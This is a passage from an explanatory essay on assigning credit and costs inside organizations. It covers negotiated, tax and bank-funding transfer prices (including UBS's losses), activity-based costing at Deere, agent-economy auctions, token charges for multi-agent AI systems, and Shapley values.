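The alternative is to let the two managers bargain. They know their own businesses, and if they share a gain they have a reason to make it as large as possible. But bargaining also has a weakness, which economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a machine that costs $60 a day would reduce the cost of a battery from $10 to $6. The company could then sell 22 drills, and its profit before fixed costs and the machine would rise by $84, from $400 to $484, which is more than the machine costs. But if the battery division pays for the machine and the managers then split the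 gain equally, the battery division gets only $42. Its manager expects this and doesn't buy the machine.

*Negotiated versus Cost-Based Transfer Pricing* compares bargaining with a system in which the supplier reports a cost that nobody can dispute. When only the supplier invests, the reported-cost system avoids hold-up, because the buyer can't bargain away part of the saving from that investment. But the supplier charges too much and the divisions trade too little, which generally does more harm than hold-up. The paper concludes that negotiated prices frequently perform better, with an exception that depends on the shape of the buying division's revenue curve.

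The battery figures show how this can happen. Under a supplier-set price, the battery division keeps the full $4 saving on each battery but sells only 10 or 11, so it gains the same $42 as under bargaining and again doesn't buy the machine. The two systems are equally bad at encouraging this investment, but bargaining still leaves the company with twice the profit, provided the managers agree on the best quantity. The managers could also solve the hold-up problem by agreeing to share the cost of the machine before anyone orders it, at least if they can foresee that they will want one.

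Real managers don't always reach an agreement. In an interview for Journal of Accountancy's *Figuring out transfer pricing* (2017), the accounting professor Clara Chen describes cases where talks fail and the buying division goes to an outside supplier, even though this can reduce the whole company's profit. Chen and three colleagues surveyed 210 division managers in China to find out how much freedom companies should give them over these prices. They predicted a suitable amount of freedom for each company from conditions such as how standardized the product was, how much the divisions depended on each other, and how much weight the company gave to company-wide results when judging managers. Pricing was less effective where managers had more or less freedom than predicted.

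The survey relies on managers' opinions of how fair and effective the process was, so we can't tell from it how much money the mismatches cost. One of its reasons for giving managers more freedom is that those already paid partly on the whole company's results can safely have more say over the price. So an internal price seems to work best when it isn't the only thing a manager cares about.

### One price for managers and for tax

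When a multinational company's division in one country sells to a division in another, the price also determines how much of the profit each government can tax. Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the example of Ford shipping engines from Germany to Mexico, where company taxes were lower. Ford might want a low price on the engines so that more of the profit appeared in Mexico. But the German division would then show less profit, and its managers might feel cheated when they received their bonuses.

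Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein (2003), in *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing*, study companies that keep two separate prices. The tax authorities see an arm's-length price, roughly what unrelated companies would have charged, and the managers see another. The best internal price is then no longer simply marginal cost, because each shipment also changes the tax bill. If *c* is marginal cost, *A* the arm's-length price, and the tax rates are $\tau_s$ for the seller and $\tau_b$ for the buyer, the buyer should pay

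$$t = \frac{(1-\tau_s)\,c + (\tau_s - \tau_b)\,A}{1-\tau_b}$$

When the seller's tax rate is higher than the buyer's, this is a weighted average of the marginal cost and the arm's-length price. With a marginal cost of $10, an arm's-length price of $20, and tax rates of 40% for the seller and 30% for the buyer, it comes to $11.43. The extra $1.43 makes the buying manager take into account that every unit shipped adds to the profit taxed at 40%. If the tax rates are equal, the formula reduces to Hirshleifer's marginal cost.

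Separate prices help because a single price can't serve both purposes well. But they don't settle the bonuses in Germany, because at $11.43 the supplying division would still recover very little of its fixed costs.

### Cheap money inside banks

The most costly known failures of internal pricing involve the rate banks charge their own units for funds. A bank's treasury collects funds from depositors and lenders and passes them to the units that make loans or trade securities. Each unit pays an internal rate for these funds, and its profit is what it earns above that rate. If the rate is too low, the unit can look profitable when it isn't.

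Banks most often left out the cost of liquidity. A bank that buys a ten-year asset with money borrowed for 90 days has to keep finding new lenders, and it may be unable to sell the asset quickly if they refuse. *Liquidity transfer pricing* (Grant, 2011), published by the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, draws on regulators' 2009 survey of 38 large banks in nine countries. Some of the banks had treated liquidity as free in part or all of their business. They charged their units for the general level of interest rates but nothing extra for tying up money for years.

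Most of the banks did charge for liquidity, but the large majority of these used one average rate. In Grant's example, the average cost of liquidity is 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point), so a unit pays $1,000 a year on a loan of $1 million whether the loan lasts one year or five. A unit that raised stable five-year deposits got no more credit than one that raised money for a year. We expect units under this system to make too many long loans and raise too few long deposits.

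The survey also found units that could borrow outside the bank and lend the money to their own treasury, or to other units, at a higher rate. They earned a riskless profit at the expense of the bank as a whole. Bonus pools were often a percentage of revenue. Many of the staff who oversaw the process were paid according to the results of the units they were supposed to check, so a correct charge for liquidity would have reduced their pay.

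The Swiss bank UBS is an extreme example of this. Before 2008, its investment bank packaged loans, many of them American home loans to borrowers with weak credit, into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). It divided each CDO into slices according to who would be paid first. Rating agencies gave the safest slice, called "super senior", their top rating. It paid so little interest that outside investors didn't much want it, so UBS kept a large amount.

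Holding a low-yield security makes sense only if the money to buy it costs even less. According to UBS's report to its shareholders, quoted in *The Sub-prime Crisis* (Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson, 2008), the bank's treasury always lent to its units at less than the London interbank offered rate, the standard rate at which banks offered to lend to one another. The treasury did not try to match the length of the funding to how easily a unit could sell its assets. The bonus system did not distinguish between returns from skill and returns from cheap funding.

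In an invented example, a trading desk buys $1 billion of super senior securities that pay 5.2% a year, using money from the treasury at 5.0%, and reports a profit of $2 million a year. If borrowing for the life of the securities costs 5.5%, the same position loses $3 million a year at that rate. Because the margin is so thin, the desk also has to hold a huge amount of the securities to earn a worthwhile profit.

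When the crisis began, UBS held about $50 billion of these securities. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) reports that UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on them, out of total write-downs of $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The Commission, which supervised the bank, found that UBS had given every business the same favourable funding terms until the summer of 2007, partly to support the investment bank's growth. Managers had repeatedly discussed the internal pricing model. In March 2007, a risk committee rejected firm limits on the balance sheet for the time being and asked the treasurer to keep working on a more sensitive model. The bank introduced the new model in the second and third quarters of that year, too late to help.

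Cheap internal funding was only one of the causes. The Commission also lists excessive trust in the top ratings, optimistic stress tests, and reports that left out positions the bank thought it had insured against loss. It found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn a higher bonus. They believed the securities were safe, but a proper charge for funding might have made the trade unprofitable whatever they believed.

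Grant recommends charging each unit the bank's marginal cost of borrowing for the same term as the asset it funds. This is Hirshleifer's rule applied to money. It would have stopped banks from charging the same rate for one-year money as for five-year money, but it might not have stopped UBS. Grant's data show that in June 2005 the extra cost of one-year money, on one common measure, was half a basis point, or $50,000 a year on $1 billion. Banks that passed on the market price of liquidity would have charged their units very little, because the market underpriced it too. The finance professor Jayanth Varma, in *Pricing of liquidity*, objects that since the crisis banks may now be overcharging instead.

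After the crisis, guidelines from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS) asked banks for a mechanism that covered all the relevant costs and risks of liquidity and gave units the right incentives. The Global Treasurer's *FSA Policy Statement (PS) 09/16* asks whether one price can do both. The battery division's loss of $200 a day suggests that it often can't.

An orchestrator that gives its subagents computing power is in much the same position as a bank's treasury. If a subagent is scored only on the quality of its own work and isn't charged for tokens, it has a reason to keep using them as long as its score rises at all. When the supply of tokens is limited, the right charge for a token is the improvement it would have produced in some other subagent's work. An average charge would be too low when all the subagents need tokens at once and too high when most tokens would go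 unused.

### Programs that buy the right to act

AI researchers tried using prices to assign credit long before language models existed. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik et al., 2020) traces the idea to John Holland's bucket brigade algorithm of 1985. In Holland's program, many simple agents bid at each step for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The agent that completes the task receives the reward from outside the program.

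As a simplified example of how the money moves, suppose a search agent finds sources, a sorting agent puts them in order, and a writing agent turns them into a report worth 100. All three bid 0 at first, and after each run every agent moves its bid halfway towards what it just received.

| After run | Search agent's bid | Sorting agent's bid | Writing agent's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
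| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |

In the first run, only the writing agent earns anything. It then bids 50 for the sorted sources, so in the second run the sorting agent earns 50 and raises its own bid. The search agent first earns something in the third run. The reward moves back one agent per run, and nobody has to work out which early decisions helped. After enough runs, all three bids approach 100.

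Eric Baum built a larger economy of this kind and named it Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes three benefits of its prices. The price of an agent's services comes to estimate the future reward from using it, the auction picks the agent with the highest estimate, and a new agent can enter only if it can be expected to do better than its direct competitors. Agents that ran out of money disappeared. Baum tested Hayek on Blocks World, a toy planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that Hayek solved more complex Blocks World problems than any earlier learning program. To solve problems of any size efficiently, it needed rewards for intermediate progress and some simple features supplied in advance.

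Neither Holland nor Baum proved that agents pursuing their own profit would solve the whole task. One obstacle is that bidders who must pay their own bids have a reason to bid low. If the writing agent has no competitor, it can offer 1 for sources that are worth 100 to it. The sorting agent then earns 1 and offers even less to the search agent, so almost none of the reward reaches the earlier agents.

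Chang and colleagues replaced Holland's auction with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In a single auction of this type, no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. A lower bid risks losing a worthwhile purchase without changing the price, and a higher bid only adds purchases at a loss. The agent that wins at step *t* earns

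$$U_t = r_t + \gamma\, b^{\,\text{highest}}_{t+1} - b^{\,\text{second}}_{t}$$

where *r* is any reward from the task itself, γ is the discount factor, and *b* stands for the bids. The middle term is what the agent gets for selling its work at the next step, and the last term is what it paid for the right to act.

When the auctions follow one another, they can still create bubbles or let a worse agent keep winning. A bubble can form because the seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, and nobody pays the difference. An agent can then bid far too much at no cost to itself, which inflates the value of everything before it. A worse agent can keep winning if it bids high enough to deter a better one. Suppose one agent could produce a value of 1 and another a value of 2. If the worse agent bids 100 and the better one bids 0, neither gains by changing its bid,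 because the worse agent already wins for free and the better one would have to pay 100 to earn 2.

Chang and colleagues solved both problems by giving every agent a copy that can do the same work. The copies value an item equally, so the two highest bids are the same and the buyer pays what the seller receives. They proved that the agents are then in equilibrium when each bids the true value of its action. That value is the total reward the group can expect if this agent acts now and the best agents act afterwards. Because the highest of these bids wins, the group follows the best possible policy.

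In effect, the copies create a competitive market, the condition under which accountants trust a transfer price. Once the two highest bids are equal, each agent's profit has the same form as a reward with a shaping bonus, with the price of a position in place of its potential. At the equilibrium, this price is the position's true value. An agent can therefore choose well by looking only at its own next sale, as the robot in the two-room maze could once its pseudo-rewards were right.

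The experiments were small. In one, agents could move the group left or right along a row of six positions, and the only reward was 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 steps. Without copies, the agents never found the best policy. In two of these versions, their bids fell to nearly zero, so the agents at the start of the row had nothing to gain by moving towards the goal. With copies, a bubble still appeared if sellers received the highest bid while buyers paid the second-highest, because the agents chose their bids partly at random and two copies rarely bid the same amount. The group learned fastest with copies and a rule that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

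In another experiment, the agents had already learned three skills: opening a door, reaching a green goal and reaching a blue one. Chang and colleagues rewarded reaching the green goal, then switched the reward to the blue one. The auction adapted much faster than a single learner choosing among the same three skills. They suggest this is because each agent adjusts only its own bids, but they call the evidence suggestive.

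These results concern which agent should act. The agents' skills were fixed and they learned only what to bid, so the experiments don't show that an agent trained on its trading profits would learn to do its job better. The proof also establishes that a good equilibrium exists, but doesn't guarantee that learning agents will reach it. Chang and colleagues say that how such groups learn is an open problem.

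### What the auction pays each agent

The search agent and the writing agent from the earlier example can trade in the same way. At the start, the search agent can look for sources, or the writing agent can write a report from memory for a reward of 40. Once there are sources, the writing agent can turn them into a report for a reward of 100, or the search agent can hand them in as they are for a reward of 20. The example assumes that every agent bids what an action is worth to it and that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

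With one agent of each kind, the sources would sell for only 20, the second-highest bid. The search agent therefore bids 20 in the first auction and loses to the writing agent, which bids 40 and writes the report from memory. If there is a second writing agent, two agents bid 100 for the sources, so the search agent can expect to sell them for 100 and wins the first auction.

| Agents in the auction | Result | Search agents' profit | Writing agents' profit |
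|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one writing | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| One search, two writing | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Two search, two writing | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the larger groups produce the best result, but the agents' profits don't show who contributed what. When there is one search agent and two writing agents, the search agent keeps 60 because it has no competitor. With two of each, competition removes all the agents' profit, although the report still needs both kinds of work. The money goes to whoever sells the right to make the first move, which here is the designer. Anyone who judged the agents by these profits would conclude that none of them had done anything useful, much as a head office might conclude that the battery division should close.

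Zero profits don't matter for choosing who acts next, because they result from correct prices. But anyone deciding which agent to improve or remove would have to look at the prices instead of the profits. If sources sell for 100 when the alternative was a report worth 40, that is evidence that searching is worth 60 to the group.

Copying a unit also costs much less in an AI system than in a company. A company that built a second battery division just to get honest bids would double its fixed costs of $200 a day, while the designer of an AI system can run the same model twice. Estimating value well is harder. Before it bids, the writing agent has to judge from a set of sources how good its report will be, and if it regularly overrates impressive-looking sources, the search agent will learn to supply them. People made the same mistake about liquidity in 2005, when its price was low because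 nearly everyone who set it held the same false belief.

Prices also cover only what somebody sells. The cleaners in the department store helped the children's clothing department by keeping the entrances safe, but they helped every other department too, and no single department would have paid for all the cleaning. Two coding agents that edit the same program at the same time have a similar problem. If one changes a function that the other relies on, the other's work fails, even though nothing passed between them that could be priced.

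## A refinement of measurement: trace shared costs to the activities that cause them

The snowy store pays for cleaning that no department buys. To work out what children's clothing earns, the store must decide how much of the cleaning cost to assign to it. It could reasonably divide the cost by floor area or by the number of customers who walk through each department. The choice affects both approaches described so far, because a division's profit and a full-cost transfer price both depend on how common costs are divided.

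Factories traditionally divided overhead (supervision, maintenance, scheduling and other costs that no single product causes) among products in proportion to the hours workers spent on each. Companies already recorded those hours to pay wages, so this method cost them almost nothing. It made less sense as machines replaced workers and product ranges grew. Kaplan (1988), in *One Cost System Isn't Enough*, complained that companies had designed their cost systems mainly to value inventory for financial and tax statements, and that managers couldn't use them to run a factory efficiently or to find out what a product cost.

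In the same year, Robert Kaplan and Robin Cooper set out their alternative in "Measure Costs Right". They argued that a company should find out which activities create its overhead, choose a cost driver (a countable measure such as the number of machine set-ups) for each activity, and charge each product for the activities it uses. This method became known as activity-based costing, or ABC. According to Brock University's *Annotated Bibliography*, Cooper and Kaplan wanted to treat the costs of virtually all of a company's activities as product costs, except for those of excess capacity and research on new products.

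Suppose a factory makes 9,000 standard units and 1,000 special units a year, with overhead of $100,000. Each unit takes one hour of labour, so charging overhead by labour hours comes to $10 a unit. But all of the overhead goes on set-ups, the work of preparing machines for a new batch. The factory does 50 set-ups a year at $2,000 each, and 40 of them are for the special product, which it makes in small batches.

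| | Standard product | Special product |
|---|---|---|
| Units a year | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Set-ups a year | 10 | 40 |
| Overhead per unit, by labour | $10 | $10 |
| Overhead per unit, by set-ups | $2.22 | $80 |

Both methods divide the same $100,000. If the special product sells for $90 and its labour and materials cost $30, it shows a profit of $50 a unit under the labour method and a loss of $20 a unit under the set-up method.

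### The parts that Deere didn't want to make

Kaplan's best-known example came from the farm equipment maker Deere & Company. In 1984 its component works in Waterloo, Iowa, was short of orders, and one of the works' divisions bid to make 275 machined parts for Deere's own equipment factories. *John Deere Component Works (A)* (March, 1987), a teaching case prepared under Kaplan's supervision, reports that the division won only 58 of them. Most were low-volume parts, which the division didn't especially want because its machines worked best on long runs.

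The transfer price was part of the problem. Deere told its factories to compare the division's direct cost (the full cost without fixed overhead) with outside bids, but charged them the full cost. In March's example, a part has a direct cost of $7 and a full cost of $10, and an outside supplier offers it for $9. Deere as a whole saves $2 by making the part, but the factory that needs it saves $1 by buying it outside. For 103 of the 275 parts the division bid on, the outside price was between the division's direct cost and its full cost.

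Many people in the division also suspected that they didn't know their own costs. The accountants had been charging the overhead of the turning machines, which cut steel bars into small parts, on two bases, labour and machine hours. Keith Williams, who managed cost accounting at Deere, and Nick Vintila, a former manufacturing supervisor, replaced these with seven. Vintila went through the overhead accounts one by one, asking what created the work behind each. An hour of setting up cost $33.76, a production order cost $114.27, and moving a load of material cost $19.42. Each part number in the system cost $487 a year, even if the division never made the part, because engineers had to plan its production and somebody had to maintain its records. About 41% of the overhead moved away from labour and machine hours.

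March gives enough data to calculate the effect on one part, A103. Deere expected to need 8,000 of these a year, made in two runs. The table below applies both methods to that volume and to invented volumes of 800 and 80,000, also made in two runs. It leaves out a small charge on materials.

| Pieces a year | Overhead per 100 pieces, two bases | Overhead per 100 pieces, seven bases |
|---|---|---|
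| 800 | $13 | $156 |
| 8,000 | $13 | $23 |
| 80,000 | $13 | $10 |

With two bases, a part costs the same per piece at any volume, so the division was bidding too low on rare parts and too high on common ones. But volume was probably not the whole explanation. In a sample of 44 of the parts, the median annual volume was about 4,000 for those the division could make most cheaply and about 5,600 for those on which it was uncompetitive, which is a fairly small difference. Machine time differed much more, at 0.4 hours per 100 pieces for the first group and 1.5 for the second. The new method cut the average charge for a machine hour from $27.56 to $16.71, which would have helped the slower parts in the second group.

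The case ends before Deere used the new figures in any bid, so we can't tell from it whether they made the company any money.

### Would the factory really save $80?

It is tempting to read the $80 as what the factory would save by making one special unit fewer. The accounting scholar Eric Noreen worked out in 1991 when this reading is correct. It requires three things:

1. The total cost divides into separate pools, and each pool depends on only one activity.
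2. The cost in each pool is strictly proportional to its activity, so half as many set-ups cost exactly half as much.
3. Each product's use of an activity is its own, and these uses add up to the total.

Suppose that half of the factory's set-up cost is fixed, perhaps because it pays for engineers on permanent contracts. Each set-up then adds only $1,000. If the factory drops the special product, it saves $40,000, or $40 a unit, by avoiding 40 set-ups. But it also gives up the $60 a unit that the product earned before overhead, so its profit falls by $20,000. The managers dropped the product because the report showed it losing $20 a unit, when it was actually adding $20 a unit to profit. The remaining $60,000 of overhead then falls on the standard product, raising its charge from $2.22 to $6.67 a unit, and that product may be the next to look unprofitable.

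While Deere's accountants were still calculating costs, its engineers were already breaking the third condition. They had begun running similar parts one after another on the same machine so that operators changed fewer tools. The set-up time for a part then depends on which part ran before it, so there is no fact about how much of a shared set-up each part caused.

In a 1987 comment, summarized by the Management And Accounting Web, Noreen doubted that managers could use fully traced costs to identify which costs they could avoid. The article *Activity-based costing systems and incremental costs* later concluded that the conditions for this are extensive and depend on the details of a company's technology.

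Cooper and Kaplan answered, in a 1992 article that Meister (2003) summarizes, that ABC estimates the cost of the resources a product uses, which can differ from what the company spends. After the factory drops the special product, its engineers have time to spare, and the company saves the other $40,000 only if it finds them other work or stops paying them. I think this is a fair defence of the $80 as a long-run figure, but it means a manager can't act on the figure without also deciding what to do about the engineers.

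### Errors that cancel each other

Even where costs are proportional, a more detailed costing system isn't always more accurate. *Simulation-based Analysis of Product Costing Systems and Errors in Product Cost Information* (Schmidt, 2025) describes three kinds of costing error. Accountants make an aggregation error when they pool costs that behave differently, a specification error when they choose a driver that doesn't match how products use the pooled resources, and a measurement error when they miscount the driver.

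These errors can offset one another, so correcting only one of them can make the total less accurate. Suppose another factory spends $50,000 on set-ups and $50,000 on running its machines. One of its products, finished largely by hand, takes 50% of the labour, 80% of the set-ups and 20% of the machine time, so its true share of the overhead is $40,000 + $10,000 = $50,000. If the accountants divide all the overhead by labour, they charge the product half of $100,000, which is exactly right, because they undercharge it by $15,000 for set-ups and overcharge it by $15,000 for machines. If they then correct only the set-up charge, they charge the product $40,000 + $25,000 = $65,000, which is $15,000 too much.

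Datar and Gupta (1994), in *Aggregation, Specification and Measurement Errors in Product Costing*, proved that this can happen. They also showed that a finer system may increase measurement error because it needs more numbers. A company can't easily check for either problem because it doesn't know its true costs. It assumes that each refinement brings it closer to them.

Labro and Vanhoucke (2007), in *A Simulation Analysis of Interactions among Errors in Costing Systems*, added errors to simulated costing systems and found that partial improvements usually made product costs more accurate overall. The exceptions occurred when errors had been offsetting each other, especially when pools that combined dissimilar activities coincided with mistakes in measuring how much of each resource went into them. Errors in charging activities to products did more damage than errors in assigning resources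 to activities, so a company with a limited budget should first improve the drivers it uses to charge activities to products. The simulated systems also tended to overcharge a few expensive products by a lot and undercharge many cheap ones by a little.

Later simulations have found similar interactions. Heidgen, Lengsfeld and Rüdlin (2014) found that the order in which errors occurred determined whether accuracy fell steadily or sometimes rose. *Interactions among biases in costing systems* (Leitner, 2012) found that several biases in the raw data could partly or fully offset each other. So refining a costing system improves accuracy on average, but a company that fixes only one driver risks making its costs less accurate.

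### What happened to companies that adopted it

The most favourable evidence comes from Britain. Kennedy (1997), in *The impact of activity-based costing techniques on firm performance*, sent a questionnaire to the 1,000 largest quoted companies and compared those that had adopted ABC with closely matched companies that hadn't. The adopters did better on both stock market and accounting measures. In an article of the same title, Kennedy and Affleck-Graves (2001) put the difference in share returns at about 27% over the three years from the start of the year of adoption.

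That is a very large effect for a change in bookkeeping. Kennedy interpreted it as causal, but matching can remove only differences that researchers can observe. A company that replaces its costing system may also have new managers or be reorganizing its factories, and either could raise its share price.

Studies of individual factories found a much weaker link with profitability. Ittner, Lanen and Larcker (2002), in *The association between activity-based costing and manufacturing performance*, found that plants that used ABC extensively had higher quality and had improved more in both quality and production speed. These improvements were associated with lower costs, but on average extensive ABC use had no significant link with return on assets, a plant-level measure similar to ROI.

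Banker, Bardhan and Chen (2008), in *The role of manufacturing practices in mediating the impact of activity-based costing*, also studied American plants. According to HKUST's *Activity based costing manufacturing practices and plant performance* (2011), 248 of the 1,250 plants in their sample had adopted ABC. They found that ABC had no significant direct effect on cost, speed or quality. Plants with ABC improved only to the extent that they also used practices such as just-in-time production and quality programmes. Banker and colleagues argue that ABC helps plants introduce these practices. Ittner and colleagues had assumed the reverse, that plants with such practices are more likely to adopt ABC. A comparison of plants at one time can't show whether ABC or the practices came first.

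The benefit may also depend on what a company does with the figures. One survey, *The Use of Activity-based Costing with Competitive Strategies*, found higher profits among ABC users that made customer service a priority, but not among users that gave it less priority. Many companies seem to have decided that the method wasn't worth the effort. Byrne, Stower and Torry (2009) report that its use among large British companies fell from 21% in 1994 to 17.5% in 1999.

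### Replacing activities with time

ABC is a lot of work to maintain. Vintila spent half a year on one group of machines, and somebody has to repeat much of that work whenever production changes. Kaplan and Steven Anderson responded with a simpler version, time-driven activity-based costing, which only requires estimating what an hour of a department's capacity costs and how many hours each task takes.

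Suppose the set-up crew in the original factory costs $100,000 a year and can work 2,500 hours, or $40 an hour. A standard set-up takes 30 hours and a special one takes 40. The ten standard set-ups use 300 hours and the forty special ones use 1,600, so the charge is $1.33 for a standard unit and $64 for a special one. The remaining 600 hours, which cost $24,000, are idle, and the accountants don't charge them to any product. This partly answers Noreen, because if the factory drops the special product, the accounts will show 2,200 idle hours and the managers can see that they haven't saved the money yet.

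The method's weak point is its time estimates. *On the determinants of measurement error in time-driven costing* (2008) reports experiments in which people made larger errors when the researchers split the work into finer activities, and strongly overestimated when they had to answer in minutes. If the crew overstates every set-up by 20%, it appears to work 2,280 hours, and the idle time shrinks from 600 hours to 220. People who fear for their jobs have a further reason to overstate. However, in the simulations in *Comparing the Measurement Error Robustness of ABC and Time-driven ABC*, time-driven ABC withstood measurement errors better than an ordinary ABC system that leaves out the cost of idle capacity.

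### When the driver becomes the target

A manager who pays for each set-up will try to have fewer of them, and often that is the intention. In the 1980s the instrument maker Tektronix began to charge much of its materials overhead by part number, as Deere's accountants did with their $487, to encourage its engineers to design with fewer, more common parts. A part used in thousands of instruments carried a tiny charge per piece, while a part used in one rare model carried a large one.

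Whether such a charge leads to good designs depends on its size. Say an engineer can use a bolt that the company already stocks or introduce a new one that is 10 cents cheaper. At 2,000 bolts a year, the new bolt saves $200 but adds a charge of $487, so the engineer keeps the old one. At 10,000 a year, it saves $1,000, so the engineer introduces it. Both decisions are right if an extra part number actually costs the company $487 a year. If head office raises the charge to $2,000 to speed up simplification, the engineer rejects the new bolt in both cases, and the company misses a net saving of $513 a year in the second.

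Some companies have accepted that kind of loss on purpose. In 1988 Toshiro Hiromoto described a highly automated Hitachi video recorder factory that still charged overhead by direct labour. Direct labour was a poor measure of what caused the overhead, but charging by it made labour look expensive, and Hitachi wanted its managers to keep automating. Schmidt cites Merchant and Shields (1993) for the general point that a company may knowingly report inaccurate costs to influence its employees or direct managers' attention.

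As with the motors and pumps, this is the difference between explaining a result and motivating people. The Hitachi figures could motivate people because they were inaccurate as an explanation of costs. Anyone who later used them to set prices would have set the wrong prices.

Cost drivers can also put pressure on the departments that do the work. *The costs of Activity-Based Management* (Armstrong, 2002) describes how companies treat staff departments as mass producers of routine services and tie their payroll budgets to the number of services they perform. A purchasing department whose budget depends on the number of orders it processes has little reason to combine two orders into one or spend a week finding a better supplier.

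### Charging agents for shared computing

A team of AI agents has overhead too. The orchestrator uses tokens to plan the work and to read and combine the results. Each new subagent needs instructions and descriptions of its tools before it does anything, much as each part number at Deere cost $487 before anyone made the part. Text that enters the context also keeps costing money, because it is part of the model's input at every later step. If a search returns 2,000 tokens at step 3 of a 40-step run, they are input again at each of the remaining 37 steps, though providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

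Suppose the orchestrator spends 60,000 tokens coordinating a search agent and a writing agent. The search agent makes 18 tool calls and produces 10,000 tokens, while the writing agent makes 2 tool calls and produces 30,000 tokens. Each runs for four minutes.

| Driver | Charge to search agent | Charge to writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens produced | 15,000 | 45,000 |
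| Running time | 30,000 | 30,000 |

If these charges enter the agents' rewards, what the agents learn depends on the driver. A search agent charged by the call learns to ask for more at once, which may fill the context with irrelevant text. If it is charged by the token, it learns to return less and may leave out the passage that the writing agent needed. Charging it by the minute gives it no reason to avoid waste that doesn't slow it down.

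Noreen's condition that cost be proportional to activity nearly holds for someone who rents a model by the token, more so than in most factories. For a company that owns its chips, much of the cost is fixed, and saving tokens saves money only if there is other work for the chips. Noreen's third condition fails in both cases whenever agents share something. If the orchestrator has to read a long brief once for the whole team, removing the search agent doesn't save its share of that reading. Shapley values are one way to divide such a cost, but an agent's share still isn't the amount that removing it would save.

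Time fails the same test when subagents work in parallel. If nine of them take 5 steps and a tenth takes 20, the team waits for 20, and making the nine faster saves no time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) therefore counts "critical steps". For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent.

If we put a cost into the reward, we also have to choose its size. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and six searches raise the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 90%. With a penalty of 0.1 per search, the agent's expected reward is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it searches and 0.4 if it guesses, so training will teach it to guess. With a penalty of 0.02, the expected reward for searching rises to 0.78, and training will teach it to search.

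*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Hongru Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of tool calls grows, instead of subtracting a penalty. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls the model made. In the version that uses GRPO, the successful attempt with the fewest calls sets the standard for each question. The trained models made up to about 70% fewer tool calls with similar accuracy. However, a failed attempt with fifty calls scores the same as a failed attempt with none, so the reward doesn't directly discourage wasted calls on questions the model can't answer.

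These experiments charge a single model for its own calls, and the accuracy of the final answer shows whether it has cut too many. In a team, the search agent can save tokens in ways that make the writing agent's job harder. To judge whether 54,000 tokens of coordination were worthwhile, the designer needs to know how much worse the report would have been without the search agent, which no cost driver measures.

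## Position three: credit each part with the difference it makes

The research report scores 100 with both agents. Without the search agent, the writing agent works from memory and the report scores 40, so the search agent makes a difference of 60. Economists call this its marginal contribution, meaning the overall result with a part minus the result without it. The sources alone would score 20, so the writing agent's marginal contribution is 100 − 20 = 80.

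The motor and pump divisions have the same marginal contributions. Measuring marginal contribution avoids a mistake that comes from judging divisions by their own profit. When the motor division designs special motors for the pumps, its outside sales fall, so it looks worse by divisional profit. But its marginal contribution rises from $20 million to $60 million, because that measure is based on the profit of the whole company.

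However, the two credits of $60 million and $80 million add up to $140 million, and the company earned only $100 million. Earning $40 million of that took both divisions, so each gets credit for the full $40 million. This double counting does no harm if head office only wants to know what it would lose by closing one division. But bonuses have to come out of the profit, and Bengt Holmström later proved a theorem about the problems that arise when shares must add up to the total. The designer of an AI system has more freedom, because rewards are only numbers and the designer can give out 140 points as easily as 100.

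### Shapley's way of dividing the whole

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide credit so that the shares add up to the total the units produce together. Each unit is credited with what it adds when the units join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 80 |
| B, then A | 60 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 | 60 |

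For *n* units, if *v*(*S*) is the result that a group *S* achieves without the others, unit *i* gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four rules, or axioms. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose it for teams of language-model agents and give three of the rules as their reason for calling it fair:

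- *Efficiency:* the credits add up to the whole result.
- *Symmetry:* two units that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- *Dummy:* a unit that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

The fourth rule, additivity, requires that if the units produce two separate results, a unit's credit for both together is the sum of its credits for each.

With two units, it is easy to see why the rules allow only one split. The result of 100 can be treated as three separate results: 20 that A produces alone, 40 that B produces alone, and 40 that needs both. By the dummy rule and efficiency, A gets all of the 20 and B gets all of its own 40. By symmetry, they share the joint 40 equally. Additivity then gives A 20 + 20 = 40 and B 40 + 20 = 60. The two divisions would split the profit the same way if the pump division paid $25 million for its motors, which is halfway between the lowest and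 highest prices that both managers would accept.

The economist Martin Shubik suggested in 1962 that companies use Shapley's method to assign joint costs. Suppose one factory needs a cooling plant that would cost $6 million, another needs one that would cost $9 million, and a single plant for both would cost $11 million. Including the first factory adds $2 million to the cost of serving the second alone, and including the second adds $5 million to the cost of serving the first alone. Charging each factory only what it adds would recover $7 million of the $11 million. The Shapley value charges them $4 million and $7 million, which covers the full cost and leaves each paying less than it would for its own plant. Charging by use, as activity-based costing does, can charge a factory more than its own plant would cost.

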